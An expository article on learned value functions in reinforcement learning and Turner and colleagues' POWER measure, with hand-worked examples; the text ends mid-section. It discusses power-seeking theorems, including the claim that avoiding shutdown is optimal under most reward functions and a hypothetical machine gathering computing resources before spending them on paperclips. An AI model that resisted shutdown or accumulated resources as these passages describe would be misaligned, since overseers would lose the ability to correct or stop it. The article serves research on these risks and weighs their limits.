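# Learned value functions and states with many options

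## What a value function is and how it is learned

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act from a numerical reward. Everything the agent acts on is its environment. Reward often comes late. A chess program, for example, may get none until the game is over, and a tea-making robot may get none until it has poured the tea. Most methods therefore estimate, for each situation the agent might be in, how much reward is still to come. The function that returns these estimates is called a value function.

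Some situations leave more options open than others. A person holding a key, for example, can do more next than a person locked in a room. Researchers who study power-seeking in AI want to know whether learned value functions give some situations high scores because those situations keep many outcomes within reach.

### States, rewards and values

The usual formal model is the Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state, which includes everything about the present that affects what happens next. The agent picks an action, and the environment returns a reward, a single number that may be zero or negative. A transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and the action. The agent acts according to a policy, which gives the probability of each available action in each state.

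What the agent should maximise is the return, the sum of all later rewards with distant ones counted for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, illustrates its effect with γ = 0.99, at which a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 from fifteen steps away and 0.84 from seventeen. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step, so an agent with γ = 0.9 has a horizon of roughly ten steps. Outcomes far beyond that horizon add almost nothing to a state's value, however many there are.

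The value of a state s under a policy π is the return the agent can expect if it starts in s and follows π from there:

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,G_t \mid S_t = s\,]$$

A state's value depends on the agent's policy. The same chess position is worth more to a strong player than to a beginner. The optimal value, written V\*(s), is the value under the best possible policy for a particular reward function, so changing the reward function changes the optimal values. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, treat a state's optimal value for a given reward function as the agent's ability to achieve that one goal from that state.

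### Temporal-difference learning

An agent usually has to learn values from experience. The obvious way is to play an episode to its end, add up the discounted rewards that followed each state, and move the state's estimate some way toward that total. These are Monte Carlo methods. Temporal-difference (TD) learning does not wait for the end. In the simplest version, which the textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* sets out, the agent makes this update after every step from a state S to a next state S′ with reward R:

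$$V(S) \leftarrow V(S) + \alpha\,[\,R + \gamma V(S') - V(S)\,]$$

The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves. The bracketed term is the TD error, the difference between the old estimate and a slightly better informed one. The better informed estimate uses the reward just received and the estimate for the next state. Researchers call this bootstrapping because the method updates one estimate using another. A state that ends the episode has value zero by definition. In 1988 Sutton gave the first formal results on these methods.

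Suppose an agent moves through a chain of two states. In the first, it has just picked up a key, and in the second, it stands at a locked chest with the key. Opening the chest gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and there are no other rewards. Both value estimates start at zero, with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5.

On the first pass, the agent moves from the key to the chest. The reward is 0 and the chest state's estimate is still 0, so the key state's estimate stays at 0. The agent then opens the chest, and the chest state's estimate moves halfway from 0 to 1, reaching 0.5. On the second pass, the key state's target is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and its estimate moves halfway there, to 0.225. The chest state's estimate then moves halfway from 0.5 to 1, reaching 0.75.

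| Pass | Key in hand | At the chest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.619 | 0.938 |
| 10 | 0.890 | 0.999 |
| Limit | 0.9 | 1 |

Holding the key never pays anything, yet its value climbs to 0.9, because a state that pays follows it. (A Monte Carlo learner would have reached 0.45 for the key on the first pass, since it uses the full return of 0.9 as its target. Both methods head for the same limit here.)

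Adding a second, empty chest changes nothing under the best policy, because the agent still opens the chest with the reward. The key is still worth 0.9. Under a policy that picks a chest at random, standing before the chests is worth 0.5 and holding the key is worth 0.45. So in a single fixed task with no surprises, an extra outcome with no greater reward adds no value, and it lowers the value for an agent that chooses badly. If learned values do rise with the number of outcomes, the cause must be variety or uncertainty. The chest with the reward may change from task to task, in which case the key is useful in all of them. Or the task may stay fixed while events within it vary, as when a chess opponent's reply blocks one plan and the player needs another.

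The limits in the table also depend on having a separate entry for each state and a chain that never varies. Large systems replace the table with a neural network, where changing one estimate changes others too. Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, warns against assuming that convergence carries over from tables to networks, because the target of each update shifts as the network changes and errors can lead to later errors. A network's score for a state may therefore differ from the state's true value for reasons unrelated to options.

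### Actors, critics and value heads

Some agents simply choose the action with the highest estimated value. Actor–critic methods instead learn both a policy, called the actor, and a value function, called the critic. The critic guides the actor's training, usually through the TD error, so actions that turn out better than predicted become more likely and actions that turn out worse become less likely.

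The key chain shows how this works before any reward arrives. Suppose the agent is one step before the key and the critic's estimates have converged, so this state has a value of 0.81. Picking up the key gives a TD error of 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0, as predicted. Waiting a step gives 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.81 = −0.081, so training makes waiting less likely. The environment gives no reward in either case, so the whole training signal comes from the critic's scores.

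In a neural network, policy and value often share most of their layers and separate only at the end. The output that predicts value is called the value head. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, describes this layout in AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from the company DeepMind. AlphaGo Zero has one network with 19 hidden layers and two outputs, whereas the original AlphaGo had three networks. AlphaZero, which also plays chess, has the same kind of network. Its value head outputs a single number between −1 and 1, and training pushes that number toward the final result of the game, which is a Monte Carlo target (*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, 2026). A system can have a value head without using TD learning, or the reverse, because "value head" refers to where in a network the prediction comes out and "TD learning" to how the prediction is trained.

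### Many tasks in one environment

Here, training across many tasks means that the reward function or goal varies while the environment stays the same. For example, opening the red chest might give the reward in one episode and opening the blue one in another. Other sources use the term more loosely. *Reinforcement Learning* reserves "multi-task" for tasks that may differ in their dynamics as well as their rewards, and uses "goal-conditioned" where the reward is 1 exactly when the agent reaches the current goal. The difference matters for interpreting results, since a critic trained on many different robot bodies was trained in many environments, not just on many goals within one.

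Large current experiments tend to mix the two. In *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical*, Nauman, Cygan and colleagues (2025) used TD learning to train critics of up to a billion parameters on a total of 283 simulated tasks, ranging from humanoid walking to Atari games. Each task had its own learned embedding, a short list of numbers that the critic received along with the state. This worked better than giving each task a separate output head at every model size they compared. Such a critic is task-conditioned, meaning it can score the same state high for one task and low for another. A task-blind critic gets no information about the current task, so it has to give each state a single score for all tasks.

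Other systems describe the task in words. *RynnValue* (2026) presents a value model for robots that uses camera observations and a written instruction to estimate the time left until the task is complete. *Learning While Deploying* (2026) trained general-purpose robot policies with reward only at the end. The learned value rose as the robot neared completion in a successful tea-making episode, and stayed lower after progress stopped in a failed one. The researchers plot the value for a few chosen episodes and offer the curves only as qualitative diagnostics.

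Values like these seem to measure progress toward one outcome, and that progress can reduce an agent's options. An agent that holds a key to five chests has more options than one that has already put the key in the right chest's lock. In the worked example, the value still rises from 0.9 to 1 along the way.

### Options, or something that goes with them

An option-rich state is one from which the agent can reach many distinct outcomes. ("Option" has its everyday sense here, not the reinforcement learning sense of a multi-step action.) Turner and colleagues formalize this by listing, for each state, every pattern of future visits that some policy could produce. A terminal state, where every action leads back to that state, has only one such pattern. They also cite 2015 work by Schaul and others on learning regularities across the value functions of different goals, which suggests that some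 states are valuable for many reward functions.

The central question is when a learned value rises with the number of outcomes the agent can reach, and whether it then measures options or only something correlated with them. For example, a key that opens five chests also tends to lie a few steps from whichever chest holds the reward. An agent that is still alive can reach more outcomes than a dead one, but it also has more time to collect reward, so a critic could learn to assign high value to survival without representing the number of options. To tell these apart, one could compare states that are equally far from reward and differ only in how many outcomes they lead to. It also helps to have measures that do not depend on what a network learned, such as POWER, an average of optimal values over many reward functions, or empowerment, the information in bits that an agent's actions can convey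 to its future states.

Knowing how a critic scores states does not settle how the agent behaves. A high score from a critic, an action that leads to a high-scoring state, and a lasting preference for such states are easy to confuse, but evidence for one is often weak evidence for the next.

A high score is a forecast of reward. It may have no effect on behaviour, because developers often discard the critic once training ends and run the actor alone. Even a system that uses its value estimates while acting may gain little from them. In *V-VLAPS*, Ren, Salamatian and colleagues (2026) added a value head to a robot policy and used it to guide a search over possible actions. At the default search budget, this search only matched one without values overall across five sets of tasks. In many of the hard failures, the search ran out of time at its starting point, where the predicted values barely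 differed.

When an agent takes an action that leads to a high-scoring state, the action alone does not show why the agent took it. Turner and colleagues define power-seeking in terms of behaviour. One action seeks more power than another if the states it leads to have, on average, at least as much power. The definition does not refer to what the agent wants, so picking up the key can qualify even if the agent would drop it as soon as the chest opens. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise says that behaviour people describe as power-seeking can be optimal under a criterion that places no intrinsic value on power. It treats whether a trained system acts on that incentive as a separate empirical question.

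An agent with a lasting preference for the option-rich state would still favor it after it had stopped being useful, for instance by keeping the key instead of opening the chest. An agent with accurate values for the original reward has no reason to do this, because an unused key earns no reward. But the preference can arise if the value of a means gets mixed into the reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example with three states. The agent spends long stretches in a common state with a reward of 0, must pass through an intermediate state with a reward of −1, and then reaches a goal state with a large reward M before returning to the common state. It can stay in the intermediate state as long as it likes.

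Let M be 100, and let the agent have a 1 in 100 chance of leaving the common state at each step. Moving on each time earns about 0.97 per step on average. Suppose the designer mistakenly assigns the intermediate state a reward of 5, a twentieth of the goal's reward. Under the mistaken reward, staying there earns 5 per step and moving on earns about 1.03, so the best policy is to stay forever, even though the true reward for staying is -1 per step. Marklund and colleagues prove that a standard way of learning rewards from human choices can also produce this mistake, when people choose between courses of action partly by where those courses lead.

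## A small environment worked by hand: power as average optimal value

In *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power*, an early version of their paper on optimal policies, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) treat power as the ability to achieve goals in general. Their measure, POWER, averages a state's optimal value over many reward functions. In a small environment, it can be calculated entirely by hand.

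This environment is modelled on an example from the paper. An agent at a start state has three moves. The first leads to a dead end, where it stays permanently. The second leads to the left state, from which it can step into room C or room D, and both rooms lead straight back to the left state. The third leads to the right state, from which it can step into room A or room B, and it then stays in that room forever. Every move is deterministic.

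### Visits and values

Turner and colleagues write each pattern of future visits as a visit distribution, a list with one entry per state. Each entry is the sum of visits to that state, discounted in the same way as rewards, with a visit now counting as 1. The entries always add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9.

At that discount rate, an agent in the dead end has only one possible visit distribution, with all 10 on the dead end. From the right state there are two: 1 on the right state and 9 on room A, or 1 on the right state and 9 on room B. From the left state there are also two. An agent that always picks room C alternates between the left state and C, which puts about 5.26 on the left state and 4.74 on C, and the other distribution has D in place of C. (A policy here has one fixed move per state. Switching between C and D would never beat sticking to the better room.)

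Rewards in this setting belong to states rather than to moves, so a state's value includes the reward for being there now. To get the value of a policy π under a reward function R, multiply each entry of its visit distribution f by the reward of that state and add up the results:

$$V^{\pi}_R(s) = \sum_{s'} f^{\pi}_s(s')\,R(s')$$

Suppose the reward is 0.3 in the right state, 0.8 in room A and 0.4 in room B. Going to A is worth 0.3 + 9 × 0.8 = 7.5, and going to B is worth 0.3 + 9 × 0.4 = 3.9. The optimal value of the right state is the larger of these, 7.5. A different reward function would change the rewards in these sums but not the visit distributions, which depend only on the environment and the discount rate.

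### Average optimal value and POWER

Now let the reward function vary. Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The average optimal value of a state is its optimal value averaged over these reward functions:

$$V^*_{\text{avg}}(s,\gamma) = \mathbb{E}_R\,[\,V^*_R(s,\gamma)\,]$$

The agent picks its best route for each reward function before the values are averaged, so from the right state it always gets the better of A and B. The chance that both rewards fall below x is x², so the larger reward averages 1 − ∫₀¹ x² dx = 2/3. The right state's own reward averages 1/2, so its average optimal value at γ = 0.9 is 1/2 + 9 × 2/3 = 6.5.

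An agent that had to choose a room before it knew the rewards would average 1/2 + 9 × 1/2 = 5, the same as the dead end's value. Knowing the rewards before choosing raises the average by 1.5. This increase is the option premium, the extra value a state has because the agent can choose among its outcomes once it knows the task.

Turner and colleagues also give a more practical reading. If an agent can get from any state to any other, receives a new task every so often, and has as much free time as it needs between tasks, the best state for it to wait in is the one with the highest average optimal value.

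As a measure of power, average optimal value has two awkward features. It includes the reward of the current state, which the agent can no longer do anything about. It also grows without limit as the discount rate nears 1: the dead end is worth 5 at γ = 0.9, 50 at γ = 0.99 and 500 at γ = 0.999, though its options never change. POWER corrects for both:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\big(V^*_{\text{avg}}(s,\gamma) - \mathbb{E}[R(s)]\big)$$

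The subtraction removes the state's own reward. If every state draws its reward from the same distribution, this lowers every state's average by the same amount and doesn't change the ranking. It matters when the distributions differ, because a state that gives a high reward once and then leads to a dead end with low rewards would otherwise look powerful. The remaining discounted visits add up to γ/(1 − γ), so the factor in front turns the total into an average reward per future step. If rewards are between 0 and 1, POWER is too, and it approaches a finite limit as γ nears 1.

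For the dead end at γ = 0.9, POWER is (5 − 0.5)/9 = 1/2. For the right state it is (6.5 − 0.5)/9 = 2/3. Neither figure depends on the discount rate. From the left state, the agent gets the better of C and D at the next step, which averages 2/3, then the left state's own reward, which averages 1/2, then the better room again, and so on:

$$\text{POWER}(\text{left},\gamma) = (1-\gamma)\left(\tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{2}\gamma + \tfrac{2}{3}\gamma^2 + \dots\right) = \frac{\tfrac{2}{3}+\tfrac{1}{2}\gamma}{1+\gamma}$$

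| State | Average optimal value, γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | POWER, γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead end | 1.00 | 5.00 | 50.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Left state | 1.11 | 5.79 | 58.3 | 0.611 | 0.588 | 0.584 |
| Right state | 1.17 | 6.50 | 66.5 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

A very short-sighted agent has almost the same POWER in the left and right states, because both offer a choice of two rooms at the next step. A far-sighted agent has less POWER in the left state than in the right, because it has to return to the left state every other step instead of staying in the room it prefers. POWER therefore differs from a count of reachable states, which would rank the left state at least as high as the right, since an agent in the left state can reach C, D and the left state itself. Empowerment, which is measured in bits, comes close to such a count in deterministic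 environments, and it needs a separately chosen horizon, whereas POWER uses the discount rate.

### What each further option adds

Suppose the right state has n rooms instead of two, each one step away and each a place where the agent can stay. The state's POWER is then the average of the best of n uniform draws, which is n/(n + 1). One room gives 1/2, two give 2/3, three give 3/4 and ten give 10/11. The second room adds 1/6, the third adds 1/12, and an eleventh would add only 1/132. With ten rooms, one probably has close to the maximum reward already, so another rarely improves on it by much.

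The exact curve comes from the uniform distribution. If each room instead independently gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/10 and otherwise nothing, POWER is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. It is 0.1, 0.19 and 0.271 for one, two and three rooms, and it flattens much more slowly. Whenever the rooms' rewards are drawn independently from a single distribution, each extra room adds no more than the one before it. But if every task gives a reward of 1 in exactly one of ten rooms, each equally likely, and nothing elsewhere, a state that leads to n of them has POWER n/10, and the tenth room adds as much as the first. Whether a learned value should flatten as options increase therefore depends on how the tasks distribute rewards.

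POWER also depends on how many steps away the options are. Turner and colleagues prove that if a state allows only one move, its POWER is a weighted average of 1/2 (for uniform rewards) and the POWER of the next state, with weights 1 − γ and γ. A state with two rooms one step away has POWER 2/3. A state with one forced step before a choice of three rooms has POWER 1/2 + γ/4, which is higher only if γ is above 2/3. At γ = 0.9, a state with ten forced steps before a choice of ten rooms has a POWER of about 0.643, less than the state with two rooms one step away.

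### What "most reward functions" means

Real reward functions are unlikely to be uniform random numbers, so in the 2021 version of the paper, Turner and colleagues look for results that follow from symmetries in the environment. Of these results, Proposition 6.6 is the one about the POWER of states.

Suppose state P leads only to outcome X, while state Q leads to outcome Y or outcome Z, and the agent stays in whichever outcome it reaches. Swapping the labels P and Q, and the labels X and Y, turns any pattern of visits starting from P into one the agent can produce from Q. The agent can also reach Z from Q. In the language of the proposition, Q's visit distributions contain a copy of P's.

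There are six ways to assign the rewards 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 to X, Y and Z. P has the better future only in the two where X gets 0.9. Swapping the rewards of X and Y in either of these gives Y the 0.9, and Q then has the better future. Each assignment that favours P can therefore be paired with a different one that favours Q, so Q is favoured in at least half of the assignments that favour either state. Here Q is favoured in four of the six, because Z gets the 0.9 in the remaining two.

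Proposition 6.6 applies the same reasoning to POWER. It considers any probability distribution over reward functions with bounded rewards, along with every distribution produced by relabelling the states. Suppose Q contains a copy of P's useful visit distributions, meaning those that are uniquely best for some reward function. Then, at every discount rate, the number of these reward distributions that give Q more POWER than P is at least as large as the number that give P more POWER than Q. The result covers a reward function known with certainty, as well as independent, identically distributed rewards. In the second case, relabelling leaves the reward distribution unchanged, so Q, with its extra outcome, has more POWER than P.

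Here, "most reward functions" means that, for any starting reward function or belief, at least half of the relabellings that favour one side over the other favour the side with more options.

A similar argument applies to actions. Turner and colleagues use a textbook gridworld with eleven states in which the agent can stay. If rewards are independent and identically distributed and the agent is far-sighted, each of these states is equally likely to be the best place to end up. So if one of them represents shutdown, avoiding shutdown is optimal under 10/11 of reward functions.

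One objection is that people do not pick rewards by shuffling labels. A designer who wants the agent to end up in X will write a reward function that favours X, so the relabellings that favour Y or Z will never come up. The 10/11 is a share of possible reward functions under a neutral distribution, not a 91% chance that the next trained agent resists shutdown. Turner and colleagues accept that a sufficiently tailored distribution could favour any action. They reply that ordinary tasks seem to favour power anyway, because an agent rewarded each time it cleans a room, makes coffee or creates a vaccine gets no more reward once someone has switched it off. That seems right for those tasks, but the argument relies on the particular tasks and not on the vote over relabellings.

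Turner and Tadepalli later extended the argument beyond optimal policies in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* examines how relevant such theorems are to existential risk from AI. Turner has also become more critical of the original work, and in a 2023 note on a post about the theorems, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, called the post's narrow technical claims correct but "practically irrelevant to alignment".

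### More POWER, but optimal less often

Rohin Shah and Vanessa Kosoy pointed out that optimal agents do not necessarily head for the states with the most POWER. *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* uses a choice of schools to explain why.

A student can go to college, which leads to either of two careers, or to trade school, which leads to a third career or to college. The careers have independent, uniformly distributed rewards, and the student receives the chosen career's reward forever after. The schools give no reward.

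From college the student can reach two careers, each one step away, so college has POWER 2/3. From trade school the student can reach all three careers, but two of them take an extra step. Trade school has POWER 1/2 + γ²/4, which is about 0.70 at γ = 0.9 and approaches 3/4 as γ nears 1, so it has more POWER than college for a patient student.

Yet going to trade school first is optimal for only 1/3 of reward functions. Each of the three careers has a 1/3 chance of being the best one, and the student should start at trade school only if the trade career is best. Otherwise the student should go straight to college, because the detour delays the career by a step and has no benefit.

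| First move | POWER of the state it leads to (γ near 1) | Share of reward functions for which it is optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Trade school | 3/4 | 1/3 |
| College | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The two columns differ because POWER is calculated as if the student were already at trade school, so it counts every career reachable from there, including the two that are quicker to reach from the starting point. The share of reward functions for which a school is the optimal choice depends on where the student is now. Proposition 6.6 doesn't settle this choice, because it compares the POWER of states and doesn't claim that an optimal agent will go to the state with more. Turner and colleagues' results about actions require further conditions, such as the two actions leading to separate parts of the environment. The schools don't meet that condition, because trade school leads on to college.

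The phrase "gaining power" can mislead for a more general reason. In an environment without chance, an agent can already reach any long-run outcome that it could reach from a later state, by going to that state first. As γ nears 1, the delay stops reducing the outcome's value, and Turner and colleagues show that POWER can then only stay level or fall along any path. For such an agent, seeking power means keeping the power it has. The patient student, for example, starts with a POWER of 3/4, keeps it by going to trade school and loses some of it by going to college.

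### Agents that cannot act optimally

POWER assumes that the agent finds the best policy for every reward function. Turner and colleagues use a lottery to show the problem with this assumption. Under some policy, a person picks the winning ticket, but it would be odd to say that the person has the power to win. Turner and colleagues therefore define a second version of POWER, which depends on how well the agent turns goals into behaviour.

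Let pol be a function that takes a reward function and a discount rate and returns the policy the agent would actually follow. The agent takes one step from s to some state s′ under that policy and continues with it from there:

$$\text{POWER}^{\text{pol}}(s,\gamma) = \mathbb{E}_R\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\,(1-\gamma)\,V_R^{\text{pol}(R,\gamma)}(s',\gamma)\,\big]$$

If pol always returns an optimal policy, this is ordinary POWER.

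The paper's example has 10 to the power of 10¹⁰ actions. Half of the actions at the start lead to an easy room and half to a hard room. In the easy room, half of the actions lead to outcome 1 and half to outcome 2. In the hard room, one action leads to outcome 3, one leads to outcome 4, and all the others lead to outcome 5. An agent that explores at random will soon find outcomes 1, 2 and 5, but has practically no chance of ever finding 3 or 4.

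They consider three versions of pol. The first knows nothing about the environment and acts at random whatever the reward function, so goals make no difference to its behaviour. The second knows how to reach outcomes 1, 2 and 5 and goes to the best of them. The third has solved the whole environment and chooses among all five. With uniform rewards and γ near 1, the numbers are:

| What the agent knows | At the start | In the easy room | In the hard room |
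|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random actions) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Outcomes 1, 2 and 5 | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Everything | 5/6 | 2/3 | 3/4 |

The hard room has more POWER in the ordinary sense, but an agent with partial knowledge does better in the easy room, where it can use the available options. The first column also shows that the agent can gain this kind of power just by learning. It goes from 1/2 to 5/6 without leaving the start.

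This version is a better standard for judging a trained critic, because a critic learns the value of the agent's current policy rather than the optimal one. If the actor has never found outcomes 3 and 4, a critic that scores the hard room below the easy one may be entirely accurate. Judged against ordinary POWER, the same critic would seem to have missed some options.

### Maps of POWER in gridworlds

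Calculating POWER by hand is impractical beyond a few states. Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, computed it numerically in gridworlds, where an agent moves between neighbouring cells or stays where it is. The program drew many reward functions, with an independent uniform reward in each cell, and found the optimal values for each function by value iteration. This method repeatedly updates every state's value from the known rules of the environment until the values settle. The program then averaged the results and applied the two corrections to get a POWER figure for each cell. Maps of these figures show a property of the grids themselves, since no trained critic was involved.

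In a three-by-three grid, the centre had more POWER than the corners. An agent in the centre can move in four directions and is never more than two steps from any cell, while an agent in a corner may be four steps from the best cell.

In a maze with γ = 0.01, where the agent barely looks past its next step, POWER was lowest at dead ends, higher in corridors and highest at junctions, and it was roughly the same at all cells of one type. This matches the hand calculation. When only the next step counts, POWER is the expected highest reward among the cells the agent can occupy next, including its current one. A dead end has two such cells, a corridor cell three and a three-way junction four, so their POWER should be close to 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5.

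With γ = 0.99, the high values gathered around a few cells near the middle of the maze. Harris compares two junctions that offer the same number of moves. From one, the far corner is at least 10 steps away, and from the other, no cell is more than 7 steps away. The short-sighted agent has about equal POWER at both, but the far-sighted agent has more at the central one. An irregular grid of 220 cells showed the same shift from many local junctions to a few central places.

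The far-sighted maps show where POWER peaks, but they are a poor guide to how far the peak rises above its surroundings. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can step back and forth between two states, their POWER differs by at most (1 − γ)/γ, which is about 0.01 at γ = 0.99. In a maze where the agent can undo every move, the differences between cells shrink toward zero as γ nears 1, because a patient agent can get to the best cell from anywhere. Harris's animation across discount rates stretches the colours to fit the highest and lowest values in each frame, so a bright centre may have only slightly more POWER than the cells around it.

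Harris also notes that POWER always rises as the agent becomes more far-sighted. This is true in these mazes, where the agent can stay in any cell, but not in every environment. In the worked example, the left state's POWER falls from 0.611 to 0.584 as γ rises from 0.5 to 0.99, because its rooms keep sending the agent back.

A commenter on the maps asked whether babies would have more power than adults under this definition, since every decision in a finite life closes off others. Harris agreed that they would. This result is hard to avoid with ordinary POWER, which cannot rise along a path when γ is near 1. The version for imperfect agents gives a more sensible answer, because a baby does not yet know how to reach most of the outcomes open to it.

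The same commenter raised the case of a machine built to make paperclips and bad at everything else. Most people would call it powerful if it were superhumanly good at that one job, yet an average over all goals would rate it poorly. Harris replied that such a machine might first move to states that are useful for many goals, such as having a great deal of computing hardware, and then use up those resources making paperclips until it had no options left. Harris suggested testing for this pattern in smaller agents by recording the POWER of each state an agent passes through and checking whether it rises and then falls. In the worked example, POWER falls from 2/3 to 1/2 when an agent steps from the right state into its preferred room, even though that is the best move for its reward function.

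## A critic that is not told which task it is in

POWER is an average over reward functions, and it has to be calculated deliberately. A task-blind critic, which gives each state a single score for all its tasks, can learn a similar average without anyone intending it. Under the right conditions, that score equals POWER for an imperfect agent, up to a change of scale, and rises with the number of useful options. But these conditions are easy to break, and when they are broken, a corridor with one exit can score as high as a hall with four doors.

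### The mean over tasks

Suppose a critic scores the same state 100 times, and the agent then earns a return of 1 after 30 of those visits and 0 after the other 70. Training penalises the squared difference between the critic's score v and each return, which averages 0.3(1 − v)² + 0.7v². This is lowest at v = 0.3, the mean return. For any set of returns, the single score with the smallest average squared error is their mean.

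Grouping the visits by task splits the mean into parts:

$$V_{\text{blind}}(s) = \sum_k P(k \mid s)\,V_k(s)$$

V_k(s) is the value of state s in task k, under the policy the agent follows in that task. P(k | s) is the share of visits to s that happen in task k. *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (Allen, Kirtland and colleagues, 2024) derives the same formula for any agent whose observations leave part of the true state hidden. An unlabelled task is one such hidden variable, and a teammate's behaviour is another. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes critics that see only one agent's history and so average over whatever the other agents might be doing.

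Both papers weight a visit at step t by γᵗ, so early visits count more than late ones. If a training program weights all steps equally, the shares are unweighted. Either way, the shares depend on the agent's policy as well as on how often each task comes up, because the policy determines which states the agent visits in each task.

### When the mean equals POWER

The version of POWER for imperfect agents averages the value of the policy the agent would actually follow for each reward function. With rewards attached to states, a state's value is its own reward plus γ times the value of the next state. Averaging this over tasks gives

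$$V_{\text{blind}}(s) = \mathbb{E}[R(s)] + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\text{POWER}^{\text{pol}}(s,\gamma)$$

This is a derivation from the definition of POWER, and it needs four conditions:

- The tasks differ only in their reward functions. The available moves and the discount rate stay the same.
- The mix of tasks at every state matches the mix in the POWER average, so that P(k | s) = P(k).
- In each task the agent follows one fixed policy, which depends on the task and the current state and on nothing else.
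- The critic has converged on the mean of full returns under that policy, and it can score every state separately.

To match ordinary POWER, the policy must also be optimal in every task.

The second condition is probably the hardest to meet. An experimenter can meet it by starting each episode in a random state, chosen independently of the task, and training the critic only on the return from that first state. The condition usually fails when the agent picks its own route or the training schedule changes. If one task comes up more often than before, the critic's scores shift even though the environment and the policy have not changed.

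### The hub and the corridor

An agent can move from a start state to a hub or a corridor. The hub leads to four rooms, and the corridor leads only to room 1. Each task gives a reward of 1 in one of the four rooms, and each room is equally likely to be the rewarded one. The episode ends when the agent enters any room, and rewards are not discounted. All the numbers for this environment are derived without training a network.

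Suppose first that the policy receives the task, the critic does not, and the agent visits both states equally often in every task. From the hub, the agent always walks into the paying room, so the hub is worth 1. From the corridor it can only enter room 1, which pays in one task out of four, so the corridor is worth 0.25. (If the agent stayed in its room and collected the reward at every step, POWER would be 1 and 0.25 too, at any discount rate.)

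If the policy isn't told the task either, the room behind any door the agent picks at the hub has a reward in a quarter of the tasks, and picking at random doesn't improve those odds.

| What the policy receives | Hub | Corridor |
|---|---|---|
| The task | 1 | 0.25 |
| A hint that names the right room 70% of the time | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| Nothing | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The hub has four doors in every row, but they raise its value only when the agent can choose between them in light of the task. Let Q_k(a) be the return from door a in task k. Then

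$$\mathbb{E}_k\big[\max_a Q_k(a)\big] \;\ge\; \max_a \mathbb{E}_k\big[Q_k(a)\big]$$

On the left, the agent learns the task and then picks the best door, while on the right it picks the door with the best average before learning the task. The left side can't be smaller, because the best door in each task gives at least as much reward as any door fixed in advance. The difference is the option premium, which decision theorists call the expected value of perfect information. It is 0.75 at the hub and zero in the corridor, which has only one door. It would also be zero at the hub if room 1 had the reward in every task, since the agent would never have a reason to use the other three doors.

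The randomly acting agent that Turner and colleagues describe gets no premium either, because it behaves the same way for every reward function.

The critic is not told the task in any of the table's three rows, so withholding the task from it neither creates nor removes the premium. The premium depends on the information the actor has. Two critics with identical inputs and training can correctly score the same hub at 1 and at 0.25 if their actors have different information.

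### Who enters the corridor

So far the agent has visited both states equally often in every task. Suppose instead that it begins each episode at the start state, receives the task and goes straight to the reward. It takes the corridor in task 1, perhaps because that route is slightly more convenient, and the hub in the other three tasks. Every visit to the corridor now comes from task 1 and ends with a reward of 1, so the critic gives the corridor a value of 1, the same as the hub.

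The score accurately predicts reward, since agents that enter the corridor do go on to earn 1. But it is useless for measuring options, because the corridor still leads to only one room, and an agent placed there in a random task would earn 0.25 on average.

Exploration partly corrects this. If 20% of first moves are random, split evenly between hub and corridor, the agent enters the corridor 90% of the time in task 1 (80% from non-random moves and 10% from random ones) and 10% of the time in each of the other three tasks. Task 1 then accounts for 0.9/(0.9 + 3 × 0.1) = 75% of visits to the corridor, so the critic scores the corridor at 0.75.

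| Share of first moves made at random | Score of the corridor | Score of the hub |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 5% | 0.93 | 1 |
| 20% | 0.75 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 1 |
| 100% | 0.25 | 1 |

Only the bottom row shows the full option premium. Agents typically explore less as training goes on, so the corridor's score could rise from 0.25 toward 1 during training even if the environment stays the same. Someone comparing checkpoints might mistake this for a growing preference for corridors.

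Selection can also make the critic rank the corridor above the hub when the hub is worth more on average. Suppose room 1 still gives a reward of 1 in its task, but the other rooms give only 0.5 in theirs. With an even mix of tasks, the hub is worth (1 + 3 × 0.5)/4 = 0.625 and the corridor 0.25. If the agent never explores, the critic is trained on the corridor only in task 1 and on the hub only in the other three tasks, so it values the corridor at 1 and the hub at 0.5.

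This can also affect the actor. In the earlier case with equal rewards and no exploration, the critic gives the start state, the hub and the corridor a value of 1. If an agent in task 2 then enters the corridor by mistake, its first move has a TD error of 1 − 1 = 0, so training does not discourage it. The next move, into the empty room, has a TD error of −1. Training therefore discourages only the second move, which the agent could not avoid once it was in the corridor. An actor trained on full returns would not have this problem, because the return of 0 would count against the first move too.

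### TD(0) and full returns can disagree

The fourth condition required full returns. TD(0), the one-step form of TD learning, instead uses the estimate for the next state. When the critic is not told the task, the two methods can converge to different scores.

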